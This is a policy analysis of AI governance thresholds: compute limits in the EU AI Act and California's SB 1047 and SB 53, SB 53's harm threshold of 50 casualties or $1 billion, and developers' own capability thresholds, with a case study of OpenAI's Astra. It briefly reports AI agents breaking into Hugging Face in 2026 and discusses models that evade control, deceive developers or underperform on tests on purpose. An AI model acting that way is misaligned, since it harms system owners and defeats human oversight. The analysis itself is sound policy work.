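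The main thresholds focused attention on a few large developers, which was partly the intention, but a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. By then, a law that defines "frontier" as anything above 10^26 will apply to many models far behind the frontier.

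The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators could treat compute as evidence of how much risk a system poses, even when they apply existing laws that don't mention compute. A company that trains a very large model might then have to show that it took more care than a smaller rival.

Other risks have little to do with the size of a training run. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a modest model with hundreds of millions of users can spread an error widely. Heim and Koessler agree and say most AI rules should not depend on compute. The EU, for example, applies its copyright rules to general-purpose models of every size and has separate rules for AI in hiring. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, warns that a focus on the largest models could still draw staff and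 money away from work on present harms. Cohere competes with companies that train much larger models, but the concern is reasonable for governments with few technical staff.

### SB 1047 and the states

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious violations. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, data centres would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model.

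At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill's cost test would have excluded a run that only just exceeded the compute threshold. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that continued, $100 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations two years later, and the cost test would have raised the effective threshold without anyone deciding to raise it.

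Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of where people used a system. It would have applied strict rules to large models even for basic tasks, but none to small models making critical decisions.

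Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. But his argument about small models supports regulating more of them, and it does little to show that large ones need less scrutiny. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations. The main change from SB 1047 was in developers' duties. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information and report serious incidents, and it does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits. Heim and Koessler had recommended pairing crude measures with lighter, less final requirements, and SB 53 follows that advice much more closely than SB 1047 did.

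SB 53 also added a revenue test. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the cost of computing and also covered some models trained on the output of larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 and adopted the revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with revenue.

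| Rule | Compute threshold (operations) | Additional test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate smaller models | In force since 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
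| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, though it is a fair guide to whether a company can afford compliance and may indicate how many people use its products. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. If such a company trained the most capable model in the world, it would be exempt from California's heaviest duties until its revenue reached the law's threshold.

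An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had advised against relying on company size alone. In its June 2025 report, the group judged compute the most attractive of the thresholds linked to development cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 partly follows that advice. However, a developer's revenue matters only if its model passes the compute threshold, so a dangerous model below 10^26 operations remains outside the law however much its developer earns.

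### The case against compute

Hooker, who ran Cohere's research laboratory when she wrote her essay, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Her examples include Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

That comparison exaggerates the difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. The weaker model, Falcon, therefore used about five times as much compute, which is still a large difference for two models released within eight months of each other. Hooker also reports that the best small models on a public leaderboard doubled their average score in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Some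 of that gain may not be real, because Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, later replaced the tests and said that some models showed signs of having trained on the questions.

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 model of December 2023 three years later with

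$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^{36/8}} \approx 4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The researchers put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, which gives values from 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24, all well below the European threshold.

Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its output to train a smaller "student", which can be nearly as capable. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the student could stay below the 10^25 threshold. It adds that this may not get a developer around the rules in Europe, because the Commission can also classify models by their capabilities. The AI Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, although a regulator may struggle to trace it if another company owns the teacher.

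Compute can also improve a model after training, when people use it. Developers can let a model reason at length before it answers, or generate many answers and select the best. Hooker cites estimates that enhancements of this general kind improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as those above it, although an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Counting the compute used to run a model toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above it for one customer and below it for another.

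Training compute has also stopped rising with every release of the best-known models. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from training the model to reason than from another very large pre-training run. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and Epoch expected compute to rise again with the next generation. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training compute would place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, although GPT-5 is more capable.

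Hooker adds that risk often comes from a whole system of models and tools, while a threshold applies to one model at a time. Soares (2026) recounts in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Regulators would have learned little from either model's training compute about what the two could do together. But it would probably have led them to the right company, which is the more modest purpose that defenders of compute thresholds have in mind.

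### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. Regulators use them to find models that need testing, and the tests should then determine which safeguards are necessary. Similarly, America's Environmental Protection Agency studies a pollutant's ecological risk in detail only after finding that it has passed a certain concentration. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

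The alternatives are also harder to use as a filter. Regulators can't test a model's abilities until it exists, and a developer might make it underperform on purpose. Risk estimates take a lot of work and may miss whole kinds of accident. "Effective compute" adjusts for better algorithms, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. By contrast, a developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods usually gets a weaker model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 may be an exception, though it was probably still one of the largest models of its time.

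This is a good defence against the objection that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It is weaker when the thresholds miss dangerous models, since nobody is obliged to test those. More efficient training, distillation and extra compute when a model is in use all lead to such misses. DeepSeek-V3 shows that this can happen. Its pre-training run used about a third of the compute set by the European threshold, but a month after its release DeepSeek used it as the basis for R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. The Commission can still designate a model like that. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, although from 2027 a state agency must advise legislators every year on whether to change the definitions.

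Hooker's proposal would reduce this problem. She wants regulators to combine several measures of risk into an index and examine the models in the top 5 to 10% each year, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. The number of models to examine would then be fairly predictable. But a relative threshold always selects some models, even if none are dangerous, and it could miss many dangerous models if most models were dangerous.

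### Changing the European threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

It is less clear which way the threshold should move. To capture models with the abilities GPT-4 had in 2023, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, to about 4 × 10^23 by the end of 2026 on the estimate above. To capture only the most advanced models, it should rise. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would take the threshold from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 in three years. The two aims give thresholds more than 1,000 times apart. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison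 with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but society may still be unprepared for abilities that are no longer at the frontier.

The Act's instructions don't settle the matter. They list "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold, which Heim and Koessler think may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers train a model with 10^25 FLOP, which increases the cost of supervising them all, but they don't make such a model more dangerous.

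In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews, and no longer trying to track a fixed level of ability. They acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They are outside experts, and their study does not represent the Commission's position.

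Researchers looked for better measures in two companion studies. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine scores from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and to compare the result with a reference model's score. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to the enforcement authority, because that choice depends on law and policy as well as science. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also from the Centre, proposes considering how widely people use a model. That would cover harms such as bias, which become systemic through wide use even if the model is not especially capable.

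The Commission does not appear to have amended the threshold by late 2026, but the consequences of crossing it have become more serious. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports this work, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. Under the Act, the panel can alert the Commission to a model it believes poses systemic risk, including one below the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

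*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, urged regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, Soares reports. A team of that size may have little choice but to do so, whatever compute threshold the law sets. Some AI policy writers have already dropped compute from their definitions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for training compute.

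## Catastrophe defined in law as 50 casualties or $1 billion

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers, and a separate harm threshold to determine which risks they have to manage. A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Since 2025 these figures have spread to New York, bills in Congress and academic research.

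### The definition in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to harm on that scale. The harm must also come from the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
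- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count towards the casualty threshold in the same way as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is above it. People often shorten the figure to 50 deaths, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) did when it summarised the bill.

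SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk addresses likelihood only in the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model is certain to contribute to 40 deaths in an incident, and another has a 0.1% chance of contributing to 10,000. The expected harm is 40 deaths for the first and 10 for the second. Only the second can pose a catastrophic risk under the law, and only if a court regards 0.1% as material.

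SB 53 mostly uses the definition to set what large developers must disclose. They must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law gives officials no power to stop a model, even if it looks dangerous.

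### Earlier versions

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". This included "mass casualties" caused by weapons, with no number given, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack, or a series of them, on critical infrastructure. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity, so a court could have counted a disaster that the drafters hadn't thought of.

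An early version of SB 53 covered death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. By September 2025, legislators had lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct".

New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of 100 casualties. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, so the figure mattered more than in California. After Governor Hochul's amendments, the act uses California's figures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for both laws.

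| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | How harm adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | A series of cyberattacks can count together |
| SB 53, early version (2025) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
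| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

The change from 100 people to 50 made SB 53 stricter. The deleted words probably matter more, and their removal made it looser.

### Why 50 and $1 billion?

SB 53 opens with findings about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but none of them gives a reason for setting the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion. The committee's synopsis doesn't give one either, though it lists concessions to the bill's opponents, such as dropping independent audits. A year earlier, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 1047 as "not onerous", it pointed first to the high cost of the models covered, which has no bearing on how much harm should count as a catastrophe.

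The thresholds most likely came from bargaining. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls them as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He cites no record of the negotiations, but the casualty figure halved within months, which suggests that it was negotiated rather than calculated.

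The two figures are roughly consistent. When weighing safety rules in 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million, which puts 50 deaths at $660 million. The match may be a coincidence, and it doesn't hold for serious injuries, which the department values at much less than a death.

The American nuclear regulator's choice of 0.1% was also a judgement, but the agency published its reasoning and tried out the goals for two years, so critics had something to challenge. California has no procedure for revisiting its harm threshold, because the yearly review of SB 53's definitions excludes "catastrophic risk".

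### One incident or a thousand

Suppose that an AI agent acting on its own breaks into a payment network and does $1.2 billion of damage. That is above the threshold. Now suppose that agents carry out a thousand separate attacks that do $10 million of damage each:

$$1{,}000 \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$10 \text{ billion}$$

The total is more than eight times as large, but each attack reaches only 1% of the threshold, so none of them counts.

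SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so a court might look at how the attacks were connected. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. That would probably count as a single incident, because it was one release of one program. It is much less clear whether attacks by a thousand copies of an agent, choosing their own targets over several months, would count as one. The deleted phrase about a scheme or course of conduct would have covered those attacks more easily.

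For a cyberattack to count under SB 53, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. If criminals had guided a model through the $1.2 billion break-in step by step, the damage would generally fall outside the law.

Most cybercrime consists of small incidents. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 of 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. They also cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that total by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year, all of which could come from incidents far below the $1 billion threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that the estimate and the law measure different things, since the $500 billion includes spending on defence, whereas SB 53 counts property damage from one incident.

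The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill on AI liability. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 people, either from a single event or from the cumulative operation of one developer's models over twelve months. This would cover harm spread across many small events, but somebody would have to establish which deaths the models caused. Investigators can usually do that after a poisoning, though it would be far harder for a slight rise in suicides among hundreds of millions of chatbot users. California's rule avoids this problem because it counts only harm from a single incident.

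### Other harms outside the definition

Like any limit on casualties in a single event, the definition leaves out discrimination, surveillance, manipulation of elections and concentration of political power. It also misses slow harms, such as people losing skills as they come to depend on AI, because there is no single incident to count. Other laws deal with some of these harms. California, for example, passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025.

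The definition also excludes some sudden disasters. According to the committee's analysis, a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage, so an AI system could cause a stock market crash that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars without adding anything to the damage total. Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt, which presumably covers much military use. And if a model running a chemical plant made a mistake that killed 200 people, it might not qualify, because an honest mistake is neither murder nor an escape from human control. The casualty figure makes the definition look broader than it is, since the list of conduct excludes many ways AI could kill more than 50 people.

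### From California to Congress

Legislators elsewhere copied the definition within months. An Illinois bill, SB 3261, uses the same definition and repeats some of SB 53's findings almost word for word. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, also uses the definition, including the single-incident rule and both figures (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Another federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, largely follows the state definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

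If governments share one definition, a developer can do a single assessment for several of them, and officials can compare the results. But the shared number can seem to have independent support when lawmakers elsewhere copied it from California.

A 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center on how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen also defines such an attack by these casualty and damage figures. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper says the team chose them because "these are some of the same thresholds used" in certain frontier AI laws. That is reasonable for a paper meant for policymakers, and Casper doesn't claim any deeper justification, but it means the paper isn't evidence that 50 is the right number. An attack that killed 30 people would fall outside the definition, though it would probably provoke a similar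 political response.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill on frontier AI that gave the same figures a larger role. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the report. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those figures. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

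SB 53 uses the figures to decide which risks a company must assess and write about, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. The draft's other conditions are also narrower, because "imminent" is much harder to show than SB 53's "material" and the list of dangers is shorter. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the draft omits AI-powered fraud, which SB 53 can cover as theft by false pretence.

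Even if the threshold were reached, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could suspend it. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who test the model. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

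Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called this threshold absurdly high, in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, the California law that the draft's figures came from, and Anthropic had supported it, so Calvin's complaint is mainly about the provisions Anthropic attached to the threshold. He also objected that the draft would stop states from suspending a model to protect their citizens. The draft would override parts of SB 53 as well.

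Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he partly defended it, arguing that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut down models, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit that power. In June 2026 the government had used this kind of power to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

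Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that the threshold came directly from California law. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" such thresholds, and that this one would not affect companies' liability or the government's other powers. If so, Mother Jones goes too far in concluding that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. But citing California is a weak defence of the number, because California chose it for a law that gives no power to halt anything.

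Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the leaked text, the Commerce Department could never set its own standard for a safe model. According to Hashim, stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

### The intrusions of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Critics say this shows that the threshold is in the wrong place. Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face breach would not have met the threshold, even though any reasonable person would agree that it should have been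 reported.

The damage was far below the threshold, but the definition concerns the risk of future harm, and a break-in that does little damage can still reveal that a model could do a great deal. Under Anthropic's draft, officials could have gone to court after the breach and argued that a much worse attack was imminent. It would have been difficult to convince a judge that agents which had so far done limited damage were about to do more than a billion dollars' worth.

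The bills differ on which incidents developers must report. SB 53 requires them to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives them to get around their controls only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The committee lists the narrowing of some incidents to those that "actually result in harm" among the concessions to opponents. The FRONTIER Act is broader. Three of its four triggers for an incident report require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, and one of them is loss of control of a model. Cimino pointed out that Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so Mowshowitz's complaint is too strong when applied to reporting.

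Defenders of a high threshold usually argue that it keeps duties narrow and enforceable, because developers can concentrate on a short list of extreme dangers while ordinary product law deals with the rest. A lower figure would cover many more accidents, and a small agency might not be able to examine them all. Cimino adds that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse.

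This argument is much stronger for halting models than for reporting incidents. Suspending a widely used model can disrupt the work of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, while filing a report is little burden on the developer. Officials who hear only about injuries will learn slowly, as nuclear regulators would if they heard only about meltdowns.

The threshold may work badly even for halting a model if danger develops quickly. Cimino compared the draft's procedure with courts' emergency powers over unsafe workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He argued that officials should therefore be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also noted that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. If agents can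 go from a minor break-in to a disaster within days, officials may be unable to prove that more than 50 casualties are imminent until it is too late for a court to prevent them.

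## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

California's SB 53 leaves large developers to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. They do this by setting capability thresholds, which several had adopted before any law required a safety framework.

### Two promises in Seoul

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would explain how it had chosen its thresholds and monitor how close its models were to them. If a company could not keep a model's risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

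The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. They named two abilities that could pose such risks: helping people outside governments get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

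Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. How severe a risk is depends largely on evidence, but whether it is intolerable is a value judgement. The governments therefore left the value judgement to the companies, which only had to seek their home governments' views "as appropriate". Koessler and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, because they regarded regulators as the most legitimate source of the values behind that judgement.

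### What the governments delivered

The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no thresholds. Its final statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) only notes the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out that the programme did not include a follow-up with the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. The nearest thing to the ministers' proposals was probably the workshop on thresholds that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the summit, but it gathered opinions and did not propose a limit.

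A year later in New Delhi, 87 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that also contains no thresholds. On safety, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Companies also made new voluntary commitments there, but Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reports that these were about sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in under-represented languages. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI".

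Governments do not appear to have agreed on a shared threshold since. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that nearly all frontier AI comes from the United States, with a little from China, so most countries have no leverage. The acid rain negotiations were different because almost every country in Europe had emissions it could offer to cut.

### What the companies delivered

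A civil society group checked the companies' progress after the deadline in February 2025. Six of the 16 had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later compared 12 published safety policies. Anterola and colleagues report its counts:

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
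|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| How often to evaluate models | 9 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |

These figures show whether a policy contains an element but not how strict it is. METR noted that each policy reflects a distinct approach.

The companies had also promised in Seoul to explain how they chose their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found that the companies had set the thresholds ad hoc and given little justification.

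### Comparing three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind's thresholds below come from its September 2025 framework.

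| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | **High:** automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
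| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** helps novices make known weapons. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself | Gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | One threshold for known weapons and another for new ones |
| AI research | **High:** as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** a superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace a Google research team at similar cost | Two years of progress at the average pace of 2018–2024 in a single year |

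The thresholds for AI research are the easiest to compare, because two of them are multiples of an earlier pace of progress. Anthropic's is a doubling and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. Leaving aside their different baselines, AI that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Cyberattacks are harder to compare because OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. Suppose that a model can attack small businesses from start to finish without help. Criminals use it to make 10,000 extra attempts a year, and 1% succeed, costing $100,000 each. The added expected harm is

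$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$100{,}000 = \$10 \text{ million a year.}$$

This model would be High at OpenAI if the businesses were reasonably well defended. It probably wouldn't cross Google DeepMind's threshold, although Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe". Suppose another model can't run an attack alone but gives expert hackers advice that raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack on a power grid from 1% to 2%. That adds $500 million a year in expected harm, so the model might cross Google DeepMind's threshold without being High at OpenAI.

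These are extreme cases, and Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm. But neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. Until February 2026, Anthropic described some worrying cyber abilities in its policy and wrote that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". It dropped the category from the new version without specifying the threshold, but it still tests for these abilities.

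The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. A fixed year is useful because each new chatbot would otherwise look harmless compared with the one before it.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking after the company wrote its thresholds. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises, and three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks.

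On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It had also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

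OpenAI's threshold requires such exploits in "many" critical systems, but the expert tests it described covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have based its rating on evidence it didn't publish, or it may have chosen to be cautious. The rating is some evidence that companies will sometimes admit that a model has crossed a threshold.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its most advanced cyber abilities. For everyone else, OpenAI added training to refuse harmful requests, automatic checks for misuse, and monitoring that can stop the model when it seems to exceed its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work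 unrelated to cybersecurity.

#### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI hadn't specified them when it wrote the rule in April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI had described standards only for High models.

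After AI agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, though it never described a complete halt. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and four days later it declared Astra Critical.

OpenAI can reply that new safeguards were in place by the time it confirmed the rating, so the rule no longer required a halt. That is a reasonable reading, but it means OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed while preparing one for release. In ordinary risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the results with them. OpenAI had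 set the capability threshold in advance but not the standard that the safeguards had to meet.

It is also unclear how much of the caution came from the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the new safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra's possible rating. After such an embarrassing incident, OpenAI might have slowed down without any threshold. Still, the threshold seems to have affected when OpenAI told the public, because the announcement of 7 August came the day after its staff concluded they could not rule out a Critical rating.

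#### Were the safeguards good enough?

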